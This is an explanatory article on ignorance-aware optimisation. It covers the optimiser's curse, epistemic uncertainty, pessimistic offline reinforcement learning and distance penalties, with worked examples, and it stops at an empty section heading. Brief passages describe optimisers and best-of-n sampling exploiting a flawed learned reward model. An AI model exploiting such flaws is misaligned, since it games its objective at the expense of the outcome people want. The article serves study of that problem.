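# Ignorance-aware optimisation: using uncertainty estimates when optimising a learned objective

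## Why optimising a learned model goes wrong, and what an uncertainty term changes

Ignorance-aware optimisation adds a term for a learned model's uncertainty about each option to that option's predicted value, then looks for the option with the highest sum. An ordinary optimiser uses the predicted value alone. A negative term steers the search away from options the model knows little about, and a positive term steers it towards them. Researchers use such terms when training robots, game-playing programs and language models, and when planning laboratory experiments. They disagree about which sign is right and whether to add a term at all.

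The term "ignorance-aware", in this sense, comes from Angelos Filos's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Planning with learned ignorance-aware models* (2022), which concerns programs that plan with a learned model of their surroundings. Filos uses "ignorance" for what statisticians call epistemic uncertainty, and calls the augmented objectives "knowledge equivalents". *Ignorance-Aware Approaches and Algorithms for Prototype Selection in Machine Learning* (Terziyan and Nikulin, 2019) used the term earlier for choosing which training examples a classifier should rely on. Most researchers in the area speak of pessimism, optimism or confidence bounds instead.

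### The true objective and the learned one

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, describe engineers searching for a protocol that charges batteries quickly without wearing them out. Battery lifetime is the *true objective*, the quantity the engineers want to maximise. Measuring it for every candidate protocol would mean charging and discharging batteries until they failed. So the engineers test some batteries, fit a model to the results and use it to predict lifetime under untested protocols. The prediction is the *learned objective*, which the optimiser maximises in place of the true one. Here v(x) is the true value of an option x, and f(x) is the model's estimate of it.

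Any model fitted to finite data is wrong in places. This is acceptable for prediction if the errors are small on average. The errors matter more in optimisation, because an optimiser does not sample them evenly. It looks for the x where f is highest, and f can be high there because v is high or because the error is.

### The optimiser's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They wrote for decision analysts, who estimate the value of several alternatives and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Suppose every estimate is unbiased, so that the errors average zero for any alternative named in advance. The estimate for the *chosen* alternative is still too high on average, because an alternative is more likely to be chosen when its value is overestimated.

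The proof is short. The average of a maximum is never lower than the maximum of the averages, which gives

E[max f(x)] ≥ max E[f(x)] = max v(x).

The chosen option's true value cannot exceed max v(x). So on average its estimate is at least as high as its true value, and strictly higher whenever errors can change which option is chosen. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) also derives this bias from Jensen's inequality, and relates it to overfitting, in which a flexible model fits the noise in its training data.

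Suppose every option is truly worth 0 and every estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard error of 1. An estimate picked at random averages 0, but the highest of ten averages about 1.5, the highest of 100 about 2.5 and the highest of 1,000 about 3.2. An optimiser choosing among 1,000 worthless options will therefore, on average, select one that looks worth about 3.2. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) tabulates the expected gap between the largest and smallest of n such draws as 3.078 for ten and 5.015 for 100. By symmetry, the expected maximum is half that gap. A formula from *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives an expected maximum of 3.24 for 1,000 draws and about 4.9 for a million.

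The expected maximum error grows slowly with the number of options n, roughly as √(2 ln n). *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), a probability theory paper, includes the bound that the expected maximum of n normal errors with standard error σ is at most σ√(2 ln n), whether or not the errors are independent. Independent errors come close to this bound and are the worst case for large n. In a learned model, similar options tend to share their errors, so a search over a million near-copies behaves like a search over far fewer candidates.

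Real options also differ in value, which shrinks the bias. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) give figures for three options whose estimates have standard errors of 1. When all three have the same true value, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. This falls to 0.54 when the true values are one standard error apart (the original paper gave 0.22 because of a simulation error) and to 0.21 when they are two standard errors apart. The chance of picking the best option rises from 33% to 73% to 92% across the three cases.

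*Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) gives a more general formula. If true values and errors are both normally distributed, the best-looking of N options is overestimated on average by σ√(1 − λ) times the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. Here σ is the standard deviation of the errors, and λ is the *reliability*, the share of the variation in the estimates that comes from real differences in value. With 100 options, σ = 1 and λ = 0.75, the winner looks about 5.0 better than the average option and is really about 3.8 better, so it is still a good choice despite the overestimate.

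*Valuing Winners* (2026), which deals with randomised experiments, distinguishes the problem of inflated estimates from that of *regret*, the value of the best option minus the value of the option chosen. The right correction depends on which problem the decision-maker cares about. Subtracting 1.25 from every estimate in the example would remove the inflation at the top but leave the choice unchanged. To reduce regret, a correction has to change the ranking, so it must adjust some options' estimates differently from others.

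### When some estimates are worse than others

A model's errors tend to be small where it had plenty of data and large where it had little, which is a reason not to treat all its predictions alike. Arbuzov lists a familiar consequence, that small units fill both ends of a ranking. Small schools, for instance, turn up among the best and the worst in a table of exam results because an average over few pupils varies more.

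Combined with a large search, this quickly leads to bad results. Suppose ten options resemble the training data, are truly worth 0 and have standard errors of 1. Another thousand are *out of distribution*, meaning unlike the training data, and are truly worth −1 with standard errors of 3. The best-looking familiar option appears to be worth about 1.5, while the best-looking unfamiliar one appears to be worth about −1 + 3 × 3.24, or 8.7. The optimiser therefore picks the unfamiliar option and gets −1. A weaker optimiser that searched only the ten familiar options would have got 0, as would picking one of those ten at random.

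This is *overoptimisation*, where the learned objective keeps rising while the true objective levels off or falls. Filos's thesis describes this in planning, where a powerful search exploits the flaws of a learned model in unfamiliar situations. It also occurs in best-of-n sampling, where a language model writes n answers and a *reward model*, a learned objective trained on human preferences, selects the one with the highest score. Arbuzov traces part of the overoptimisation there to the ordinary optimiser's curse.

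Overestimates and underestimates do not do equal harm. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, prove a bound on regret which, in a slightly simplified form, reads

v(x\*) − v(x̂) ≤ [v(x\*) − f(x\*)] + max [f(x) − v(x)],

where x\* is the truly best option and x̂ is the one with the highest estimate. The bracket on the left concerns a single option: it is small if the model does not underrate x\* by much. The maximum on the right runs over all options, and one serious overestimate anywhere is enough to make it large. A model can underrate thousands of mediocre options at no cost, since nobody was going to choose them. Models trained for predictive accuracy usually count both kinds of error alike.

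### Ignorance and randomness

An uncertainty term is meant to respond to ignorance, which is different from chance. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) illustrates the difference with a coin that may or may not be fair. Your uncertainty about whether it is fair is *epistemic*, because it comes from a lack of data or knowledge, and a thousand flips would mostly resolve it. But even if you knew the coin was exactly fair, you could not predict the next flip. That uncertainty is *aleatoric*, because it comes from randomness in the outcome itself, and more flips would not reduce it.

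The line between randomness and ignorance depends on what one treats as knowable. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the full physical state of the coin could predict the flip better than chance. Some of the randomness would then count as ignorance. The usual definition calls epistemic uncertainty the part that more data can reduce, but this depends on which data are added. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case with two regions. All the training data come from the first, where every label is a fair coin flip. In the second, every label equals the same hidden bit, 0 or 1. A single sample from the second region would reveal the bit, but a million more from the first would not. An optimiser that moves outside its dataset can be in the same position.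 More data of the same kind would not supply the knowledge it lacks, although other data could.

Confusing aleatoric with epistemic uncertainty changes what an uncertainty term does. If a slot machine's odds are already known, penalising its uncertainty would be ordinary risk aversion, a preference about gambles. Rewarding that uncertainty would make the search pursue noise, with nothing left to learn from it. The distinction may not always matter to someone who simply has to choose. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) remark in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that an agent forced to make a decision may have no use for knowing where its uncertainty comes from.

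### Policies, data and the measurement of ignorance

In many applications the option x is a *policy*, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, such as when a self-driving car should brake. A program that learns a policy *offline* has a fixed dataset, such as logs of journeys people have already made, and cannot try anything out. A program that learns *online* gathers new data as it goes, so disappointing results soon bring down an estimate that was too high. *Coverage* is how well a dataset represents the situations and actions that a given policy would meet. Logs from cautious drivers cover a cautious policy well but a reckless one badly, however many miles they contain.

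Measuring ignorance requires knowing which models the data don't rule out. The Bayesian method starts from a prior, a probability distribution over candidate models, and reweights each model by how well it predicted the data. The reweighted distribution is the *posterior*. Where models with substantial posterior weight disagree about x, ignorance about x is high. The full calculation takes too much computation for large neural networks, so a common substitute is an *ensemble* of several models trained on the same task. Their disagreement at x serves as the estimate of ignorance. Young argues that this disagreement depends more on the training procedure than on ignorance.

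### The general formula

With f(x) as the learned objective and u(x) as the estimated ignorance about x, the methods share one form:

choose x to maximise f(x) + β u(x).

The number β sets how much ignorance affects the choice, and in which direction. A negative β makes the choice *pessimistic*, a positive β makes it *optimistic*, and β = 0 makes it *neutral*.

For example, three options might have been tried 100 times, 4 times and once. For all three, results scatter around the option's true value with a standard deviation of 2, which is the aleatoric uncertainty. The standard error of each option's average is this standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of trials, which gives 0.2, 1.0 and 2.0. These standard errors are the epistemic uncertainty and serve as u(x).

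| Option | Trials | f(x) | u(x) | Score at β = −1 | Score at β = 0 | Score at β = +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 5.0 | 0.2 | **4.8** | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| B | 4 | 5.5 | 1.0 | 4.5 | **5.5** | 6.5 |
| C | 1 | 5.2 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 5.2 | **7.2** |

The pessimistic rule picks A, the neutral rule picks B and the optimistic rule picks C, all from the same data. A wins when β is below −0.625, B wins when β is between −0.625 and 0.3, and C wins when β is above 0.3.

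There is a case for each of these choices. If the true values are normally distributed around the estimates, C has a 27% chance of being worth less than 4, compared with 7% for B and almost none for A. C also has the best chance of being worth more than 6, at 34%, with B close behind at 31%. Someone who chooses only once, and for whom anything below 4 would be a disaster, could reasonably choose A. Someone who will choose many times learns far more from a second trial of C than from a 101st trial of A. B has the highest expected value, so a pessimist who chooses A gives up half a point on average to avoid the bad outcomes.

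The scores in the outer columns are *confidence bounds*. A *lower confidence bound* subtracts a margin from the estimate, and an *upper confidence bound* adds one. A larger margin makes the bound hold more often. If errors are normally distributed, the true value of an option chosen in advance exceeds its estimate minus one standard error about 84% of the time.

That 84% no longer holds for an option selected from a long list, so the size of β matters as well as its sign. In the earlier example of ten familiar options and a thousand unfamiliar ones, setting β = −1 gives the best familiar option a score of about 0.5 and the best unfamiliar one about 5.7, so the pessimistic optimiser still chooses the unfamiliar one. On these averages, the familiar option scores higher only if β is below about −3.6. The size of that β is close to the √(2 ln n) of the earlier bound, which is 3.7 for a thousand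 options and increases with the number of options searched. A penalty that large would also rule out a new option that really was much better.

### Four positions on the uncertainty term

Pessimists argue from the offline case, where no new data arrives to correct an overestimate before it does damage. They therefore score each option by a lower confidence bound and choose A.

Other researchers agree that optimising a learned model can go wrong, but they doubt that an uncertainty term is the remedy, because u(x) is itself an estimate. They would instead keep the new policy close to the behaviour that produced the data. In the example, whoever ran the trials chose A 100 times out of 105, so a rule that imitates them will also mostly choose A, without using standard errors.

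The case for optimism depends on being able to recover from mistakes. If C turns out well, the optimist has found something better than A or B and can keep using it. If C turns out badly, the optimist has had one poor trial and lowers the estimate for C.

Others would add no uncertainty term. They average each option's value over the posterior and choose the option with the highest average, on the grounds that averaging already allows for ignorance. Smith and Winkler's own remedy for the optimiser's curse takes this approach. They adjust the estimates by Bayesian methods, which pull noisy estimates further towards prior expectations than precise ones and so can change the ranking even when β is zero.

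Some of this disagreement disappears once the circumstances are fixed, because a person with one irreversible choice faces a different problem from a person with a thousand low-stakes trials, but some of it remains. Statisticians dispute whether pessimism is *minimax optimal*, meaning that it has the smallest possible worst-case regret, and whether that would distinguish it from its rivals. Philosophers and economists dispute whether a rational person may dislike ignorance itself, apart from the bad outcomes it might conceal. Researchers can get evidence on how much the sign of β matters in practice by running the same system with β negative, zero and positive. Any method with a non-zero β also needs u(x) to be accurate where the optimiser ends up, which is often where the data are thinnest. This requirement matters most when training language models against learned rewards, and in proposals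 to use pessimism to guarantee that a powerful system will not cause a kind of harm nobody has seen before.

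## The case for penalising uncertainty when no new data can be gathered

A hospital is learning offline if it derives a treatment rule from ten years of patient records and cannot try treatments out. If its model overrates a treatment, patients will receive that treatment before anyone finds the error. Pessimists would subtract a margin for uncertainty from every estimate because overestimates do much more harm than underestimates.

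### Why one overestimate is enough

In its simplified form, the bound on regret from Buckman and colleagues adds the model's underestimate of the best option to its largest overestimate anywhere. The full version, their Theorem 1, replaces the first part with a minimum:

v(x\*) − v(x̂) ≤ min { [v(x\*) − v(x)] + [v(x) − f(x)] } + max [f(x) − v(x)],

where the minimum and the maximum each run over all options x. (For infinite sets they become an infimum and a supremum.) The first square bracket is how much worse x is than the best option, and the second is how far the model underrates x. A single good option with a fair estimate makes the whole minimum small, even if the model badly underrates the best option.

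The proof takes a little algebra. For any option x, the regret equals

[v(x\*) − f(x)] + [f(x) − f(x̂)] + [f(x̂) − v(x̂)].

The middle bracket cannot be positive, because x̂ has the highest estimate, and the last bracket is at most the largest overestimate. The remaining term is v(x\*) − f(x). The equation holds for every x, so we can choose the x that makes this term smallest.

Suppose the best option is worth 10 but the model puts it at 4. A second option is worth 9.5 and the model puts it at 9.3. A third is worth 2, and the model gets it exactly right. The optimiser picks the second option, so underrating the best option by 6 leads to a loss of only 0.5, while the bound is 0.7. If the model instead puts the third option at 9.4, the optimiser picks it and loses 8. The bound is also exactly 8, so it can't be improved in general.

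### What the penalty does to the bound

In the offline problem the options are policies, and nobody knows the errors. Buckman and colleagues assume that the learner at least has a function u(π) that limits them: with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate for every policy π lies within u(π) of its true value. They call a learner naive if it ignores u and simply picks the highest estimate. Their Theorem 2 gives the naive learner this guarantee:

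regret ≤ min { [v(π\*) − v(π)] + u(π) } + max u(π).

Theorem 3 covers a learner that first subtracts αu(π) from each estimate, where α lies between 0 and 1 (so that β = −α in the general formula):

regret ≤ min { [v(π\*) − v(π)] + (1 + α)u(π) } + (1 − α) max u(π).

Subtracting αu(π) limits overestimates to at most (1 − α)u(π) but allows underestimates as large as (1 + α)u(π). At α = 1, every score is a lower confidence bound, so no policy is overestimated and the maximum over all policies drops out of the guarantee. The guarantee then requires only one good policy whose value can be estimated with little uncertainty.

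For instance, the data might determine the value of the best policy to within 0.1 and the value of some other policy only to within 5. With the best policy in the first term, the bound is 5.1 at α = 0, 2.65 at α = 0.5 and 0.2 at α = 1. The bound never gets worse as α rises to 1, because no policy is more uncertain than the most uncertain one. Buckman and colleagues nevertheless write that the best α generally lies between the extremes. One reason to agree is that u is a worst-case margin and actual errors are usually smaller, so a full penalty can rule out a good policy because of an error the model did not make.

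The penalty works only because u differs between policies. Subtracting the same large constant from every estimate would leave the ranking unchanged and increase the first term of the bound by that constant.

An example in the paper's appendix shows that the naive rule can fail badly even with plenty of data. Each of 1,000 actions either succeeds, for a reward of 1, or fails, for a reward of 0. The first succeeds 99% of the time and has 10,000 trials in the dataset. Each of the others succeeds 1% of the time and has a single trial. At least one of these others almost certainly succeeded on its only trial (the chance that none did is about 4 in 100,000), which gives it a perfect average of 1. The first action almost certainly failed at least once in its 10,000 trials, so its average is lower. The naive learner therefore picks an action that succeeds 1% of the time, and adding a million more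 trials of the first action would not change that.

Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from each action's estimate fixes this. The penalty can be the margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to be from its expected value. For all 1,000 margins to hold together with 95% probability, the inequality gives a margin of 0.023 for the first action and 2.3 for each of the others. After subtraction, the first action scores about 0.97 and the lucky ones score −1.3.

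Buckman and colleagues argue that this example, with its thousand actions and lopsided data, is less contrived than it may look, because policies resemble the actions and their number grows exponentially with the number of states. A task with 20 states and 4 actions has over a trillion policies that pick one fixed action in each state. Most of these policies are bad and the data cover few of them well, so a bad one is likely to have the highest estimated value. This is a plausibility argument about real tasks, whereas the theorems concern only the worst case.

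### Pessimism and imitation on mixed data

Imitation learning avoids overestimates more simply, by copying the actions in the dataset in proportion to how often they occur. If the dataset consists of a few journeys by an expert driver, imitation and pessimism both produce a good policy. Buckman and colleagues then consider adding many journeys by a driver who steers at random. Imitation gets worse, because it now copies mostly random steering. The pessimistic learner keeps driving much as the expert did, because it takes account of how each journey turned out, and the extra journeys don't make the expert's results any less certain.

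Their experiments in 2020 included a gridworld, an 8-by-8 board on which a program moves up, down, left or right and collects rewards. They varied the data from random to expert play, and the size of the dataset from 1 to 200,000 moves. The results broadly matched the theory. Imitation did as well as whoever had produced the data, the naive learner needed broad data, and the uncertainty penalty worked with both random and expert data.

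However, the penalty in that experiment was much weaker than the theorem requires. Buckman and colleagues folded its constants into α, which they set to 1 by a manual search. By the formula in their appendix, the constant for this gridworld would be about 215 at 95% confidence. The experiment therefore supports a mild penalty but does not test the guarantee. Buckman and colleagues knew of no valid u for neural networks, so in their neural-network tests they penalised distance from the data, which they regard as a cruder form of the same idea.

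### Pessimistic value iteration

Scoring every policy separately is impossible when there are trillions of them. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) instead applies the penalty one decision at a time. The setting is a Markov decision process, in which the chances of each reward and each next state depend only on the current state and action. An episode has H steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1.

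The algorithm, *pessimistic value iteration*, starts at the last step, after which there is nothing left to earn, and works backwards:

1. For each state s and action a, estimate from the data the immediate reward plus the value of the next state. This sum is the *Bellman backup*.
2. Subtract a penalty Γ(s, a) for the uncertainty of that estimate.
3. Raise the result to 0 if it is negative, and cap it at the most that the remaining steps could pay.
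4. In each state, choose the action with the highest result. That result becomes the value of the state, which the learner uses in the backup for the step before.

Without the penalty, this algorithm is ordinary value iteration on estimated quantities. Adding the penalty in the second step, instead of subtracting it, gives a standard method for online exploration.

Consider a robot that turns left or right and then makes one more move, with only the second move earning a reward. In the data, it turned left 400 times and earned 0.6 on average, and it turned right 4 times and earned 0.9. A naive learner would therefore turn right. A pessimistic learner subtracts a penalty of 1/√n for an action with n trials, which is 0.05 on the left and 0.5 on the right. At the second step, the left branch scores 0.55 and the right branch 0.4. At the first step, the learner subtracts the penalties again, which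 gives 0.5 for turning left and −0.1, raised to 0, for turning right. It therefore turns left, having counted the uncertainty about the right branch at both steps.

The penalty Γ has to meet one condition: with probability at least 1 − ξ, the estimated backup must lie within Γ(s, a) of the true backup for every state, action and step simultaneously. Jin and colleagues call a Γ that meets this condition an *uncertainty quantifier*. The true backup uses the learner's own value estimate for the next state, so the condition bounds the error that a single step adds.

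### Three sources of loss

Jin and colleagues show where the loss of a learned policy π̂ comes from. Let ι(s, a) be the true backup minus the learner's score, so that ι is positive where the learner underrates an action and negative where it overrates one. Then

v(π\*) − v(π̂) = −(sum of ι along the path of π̂) + (sum of ι along the path of π\*) + (optimisation error),

where each sum is an average over the situations that the policy in question would meet.

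The *optimisation error* is the scores of the actions π\* would take minus the scores of the actions π̂ takes. If the learner always takes the highest-scoring action, this error is never positive, so it can do no harm.

The sum along the path of π\* is the *intrinsic uncertainty*. Because the best policy depends on the environment, not on the data collected, this term averages zero in a one-step problem with unbiased estimates.

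The sum along the path of π̂, called the *spurious correlation*, causes the problem because the same data determine both the errors and the policy. The policy therefore tends to go where the errors are favourable, which is the optimiser's curse extended over many steps.

A valid penalty removes the spurious correlation. If the estimated backup is within Γ of the truth, then subtracting Γ leaves a score no higher than the truth. No action is overrated, so the first sum cannot add to the loss. The score can fall short of the truth by at most 2Γ, once for the estimation error and once for the penalty. This gives the main bound:

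v(π\*) − v(π̂) ≤ 2 × (sum of Γ along the path of π\*).

If the penalties in the robot example are valid and turning left is truly best, the loss is at most 2 × (0.05 + 0.05) = 0.2. If turning right is truly best, the loss is at most 2 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 2. This second bound is uninformative because the total reward over two steps cannot exceed 2 anyway.

The algorithm's score for its own policy is also a useful forecast, because with probability at least 1 − ξ the policy's true average return is at least that high. With that level of confidence, the robot's owner can count on an average of 0.5 or more, whereas a naive learner's forecast tends to be too high.

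The bound depends on how well the data cover the best policy, and the learner does not need to know which policy that is. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes this as relaxing the requirement that the data cover all policies, so that they need to cover only one. If the data miss the best policy, the learner can still compete with any other policy that the data cover well. It can also outperform the people who produced the data if good decisions appear often enough among their mistakes.

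### A lucky action

The simplest case is a *bandit*, a problem with one state and one step. Suppose each action's results have a standard deviation of 1 around its true value. One good action has a true value of 1 and 100 trials, so its standard error is 0.1. Twenty bad actions have a true value of 0 and one trial each, so their standard errors are 1. The highest of the twenty bad actions' estimates will be about 1.87 on average. Subtracting a multiple of its standard error from each estimate changes the outcome as follows.

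| Standard errors subtracted | Average score of the good action | Average score of the luckiest bad action | Chance of choosing a bad action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.87 | 96% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.87 | 44% |
| 2 | 0.8 | −0.13 | 5% |
| 3 | 0.7 | −1.13 | 0.2% |

A margin of about 3.04 standard errors holds for all 21 actions at once with 95% probability, so it is a valid quantifier. The bound on the loss is 2 × 0.304, or about 0.6. The average loss is about 0.002, so the bound is very loose.

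The same penalty does worse if one of the rarely tried actions is excellent. Suppose one of the twenty is worth 3. Subtracting three standard errors from its estimate leaves a score of about 0 on average, so the learner passes it over about three quarters of the time. This is consistent with the guarantee, because the best action now has a standard error of 1, which raises the bound to about 6. A pessimistic learner accepts this because a lucky bad action and an excellent one can look the same in these data.

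### The penalty when situations share features

Counting trials works only if the same situations recur. No two patients are identical, so a learner has to generalise from similar ones. Jin and colleagues work out the penalty for a linear decision process, in which the expected rewards and the chances of each next state are linear functions of a known list of d features, φ(s, a). The learner estimates the backup by regression and uses the penalty

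Γ(s, a) = b √(φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ).

The matrix Λ is the sum of φφᵀ over the data for that step, plus the identity matrix. It measures how much data there is in each direction of the feature space. The number b sets the size of the penalty and is proportional to dH times the square root of a logarithm.

Suppose there are two features and all 99 data points have φ = (1, 0). The square root is then 0.1 for a new case with the same features and 1 for a case with φ = (0, 1), a direction the data don't cover. A case in between, with φ = (0.6, 0.8), gets 0.80, which is still high because the case lies mostly in the direction without data. If each combination of state and action has its own feature, the square root reduces to 1/√(n + 1) after n trials of that combination, much like the counting penalty in the robot example.

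The square root in the formula is also the posterior standard deviation of the prediction when the regression coefficients have a normal prior and the noise is normal. It therefore measures ignorance in the same way as posterior disagreement.

If the data cover the best policy's path well, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of recorded episodes, so quadrupling the episodes halves the loss. Jin and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, every algorithm loses at least a constant fraction of the sum of these square roots along the best policy's path. Their upper bound matches this lower bound apart from the factor b, so they call pessimism minimax optimal. Others have since questioned whether the result favours pessimism over its alternatives.

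### What the guarantee assumes

The bound holds only if the quantifier is valid. Jin and colleagues prove that it is for a table of states and actions, or for a truly linear process. The learner uses the same data to compute the next state's value and to estimate the backup, so the proof needs a larger b. They show that using separate episodes for each step reduces b from the order of dH to the order of √d H, but each estimate then uses only 1/H of the episodes. If the process is not linear in the chosen features, the proof does not apply, however large the dataset.

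The data must also come from the environment in which the policy will operate, an assumption Jin and colleagues call *compliance*. The assumption holds even if the people who gathered the data changed their behaviour as they went along or chose actions adversarially, but not if the environment changed. Records from before a new strain of a disease appeared would break it, and a count of past patients would not reveal this.

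The bound does not assume good coverage, but it is useful only when coverage is good. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, calls coverage the binding constraint in the offline case. It is usually measured by the largest ratio between how often the target policy meets a situation and how often that situation occurs in the data. If the policy reaches a situation that never occurs in the data, the ratio is infinite, and no method can reliably improve on the existing policy without further assumptions. Steier advises practitioners to estimate coverage before deploying a learned policy, and not to deploy it if coverage is poor.

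### Penalties that take account of variance

Much of the later theory concerns the size of the penalty. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of possible outcomes, so a penalty based on it is of the order of H/√n for an action with n trials, however consistent the results were. Yin, Wang and Wang (2025), in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, call this overly pessimistic. They recommend a penalty based on Bernstein's inequality, which uses the observed variance:

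Γ(s, a) ≈ √(variance / n) + H/n.

With H = 10, n = 400 and a variance of 1, the Hoeffding penalty is 0.5 and the Bernstein penalty is 0.075, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the outcomes never vary, the Bernstein penalty falls to 0.025. With a single trial, the Bernstein penalty is no smaller than the Hoeffding penalty, because one result is not enough to estimate the variance and the H/n term dominates.

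The formula includes aleatoric variance because more samples are needed to estimate the average of noisier outcomes, not because it penalises risk itself. Dividing by n shrinks the penalty towards zero as data accumulate, so a thoroughly tested gamble with a high average is barely penalised.

Yin and colleagues use this penalty to prove a bound whose main term grows with the noise in the outcomes along the best policy's path and with the mismatch between that path and the data. They give the example of motorway and city driving, which might have the same states and actions even though city traffic is much less predictable. The older worst-case bounds are the same for both. In a fully deterministic system, the loss falls in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n, so a hundred times as much data reduces it a hundredfold instead of tenfold.

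*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that value iteration with a Bernstein-style penalty needs close to the smallest possible number of samples. The monograph *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, November 2026) reports that methods which first estimate a model of the environment can reach the statistical optimum offline, even when data are extremely scarce. It adds that such complete results exist only for relatively basic settings, mostly those with finite tables of states and actions.

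*Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (Liu, 2026) extends the analysis to an objective used in training language models, which penalises departures from a reference policy. With a Hoeffding uncertainty penalty, Liu's bound on the number of samples grows with the fourth power of the horizon, the effective number of steps. A Bernstein uncertainty penalty reduces this to the third power when departures from the reference policy are penalised heavily enough, and Liu proves that no method can do better than the third power. At a horizon of 100, the Bernstein bound is roughly 100 times smaller.

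A learner that uses variance-based penalties still aims for the highest average reward. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) applies the same principle to objectives that also account for risk, for example by limiting the worst outcomes. The learner estimates the whole distribution of results under each policy, computes the chosen measure of risk from it, and subtracts a margin for error in the estimate. The resulting bound again depends only on how well the learner knows the best policy. Risk aversion is part of the objective and the penalty for ignorance is separate, so a learner can use either without the other.

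Liu also compares pessimism with a learner that adds no uncertainty penalty. If the learner can request samples of any state and action, the unpenalised method needs close to the fewest samples possible. If the data come from the reference policy and the objective only weakly penalises departures from that policy, the unpenalised method can lose a constant fraction of the achievable gain when many actions appear only rarely. The pessimistic method avoids this loss. Yin and colleagues similarly find that choosing the highest estimate is minimax optimal when the data cover every reachable state and action. The case for the uncertainty penalty is therefore strongest when the data are fixed and uneven.

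## The case for staying close to the data instead of estimating uncertainty

The guarantees for pessimism hold only with a valid uncertainty penalty, and in 2020 nobody knew how to compute one for a neural network. Researchers had borrowed uncertainty estimates from online learning, but *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) reports that these had generally worked poorly offline, where they must be much more accurate because no new data will correct them.

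A policy's distance from the data is easier to measure than a model's error, so many researchers penalise that distance instead of estimating uncertainty.

### The distance penalty

The general form is

choose π to maximise f(π) − c D(π, π₀).

Here π₀ is the *behaviour policy*, which takes each action as often as the people or programs that produced the data. D measures how much π differs from π₀, and c sets the weight of the penalty. D can be the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' probabilities, or the KL divergence, which is also used in language-model training. Some methods replace the penalty with a hard limit on the distance.

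In the first example, options A, B and C averaged 5.0, 5.5 and 5.2 over 100, 4 and 1 trials. Under total variation, moving probability from one option to another incurs a penalty of c times the amount moved. Buckman and colleagues prove that the best policy then gives the option with the highest average all the probability from any option whose average is more than c lower, and leaves the rest unchanged. With c = 0.2, the learner always picks B. With c = 0.4, it moves A's share to B but still picks C 1 time in 105. With c = 0.6, it keeps the proportions in the data and picks A 95% of the time.

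This calculation uses no standard errors, so inaccurate ones cannot distort its result. But it also doesn't account for whether B's average comes from four trials or four million.

### Distance as a crude estimate of ignorance

Buckman and colleagues call these methods *proximal*, and show that they are uncertainty penalties in disguise. In their setting a reward t steps ahead counts for γᵗ of its face value, where γ is a little below 1. If no single reward exceeds 1, no policy can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99. The argument has four steps:

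1. The uncertainty about a policy π equals the uncertainty about the behaviour policy plus whatever π adds by choosing different actions.
2. Assume the worst about any different action. The error in its own backup could be as large as 1/(1 − γ), and errors at later steps could add γ/(1 − γ)². Together these come to 1/(1 − γ)².
3. Multiply this by the total variation distance in each state, which is the share of choices that differ, and add up the results along the path of π.
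4. Drop the uncertainty about the behaviour policy, because it is the same whichever π the learner considers and cannot affect the choice.

A distance penalty amounts to an uncertainty penalty that treats every departure from the data as maximally uncertain. Buckman and colleagues call this a trivial uncertainty function. Any better estimate of uncertainty would give a tighter penalty, so in theory the uncertainty-based method is never worse.

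Their Theorem 4 gives the corresponding guarantee. Writing P(π) for the penalty added up along the path of π, and α for its strength,

regret ≤ min { [v(π\*) − v(π)] + u(π) + αP(π) } + max [u(π) − αP(π)].

At α = 1 the maximum shrinks to the uncertainty about the behaviour policy, which is usually small. But the first part of the bound grows, because a policy much better than the behaviour policy probably differs from it a lot and so has a large P.

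The penalty is also far too large to use as it stands. With γ = 0.99, 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000, although no policy can have a value above 100. Shifting 1% of the choices in a state to a better action raises the value by at most 1 and adds a penalty of 100α, so the shift cannot improve the penalised objective once α reaches 0.01. In general, the method purely imitates the data whenever α ≥ 1 − γ, including at the full strength that removes the large maximum from the bound.

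More data does not help a learner with a distance penalty either. Suppose someone repeats the trials of A, B and C a million times in the same proportions, and the averages stay the same. The standard errors become a thousand times smaller, so a pessimist who subtracts one standard error now picks B. With a penalty of c = 0.6, the learner still copies the data and loses about 0.48 on every choice.

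In the gridworld experiments of Buckman and colleagues, the proximal method did somewhat better than imitation but did not approach the best policy as the dataset grew. These experiments used a weight on distance of 1, not the 10,000 in the formula. They also tested the method with neural networks on four games from MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games. It copied near-optimal data successfully and improved somewhat on more varied data. In one game, Freeway, it barely improved on imitation, even though a learner with no penalty played almost perfectly on some of the same datasets.

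Buckman and colleagues concluded that research should move away from proximal methods, and expected better uncertainty estimates for neural networks to make these methods obsolete. They anticipated the defence that the penalty's weight can shrink as data accumulate, and replied that a principled rule for shrinking it would need an uncertainty estimate, which the learner might as well use directly. This argument holds only if the estimate is good, which defenders of proximal methods doubt.

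### Constraining actions and lowering their values

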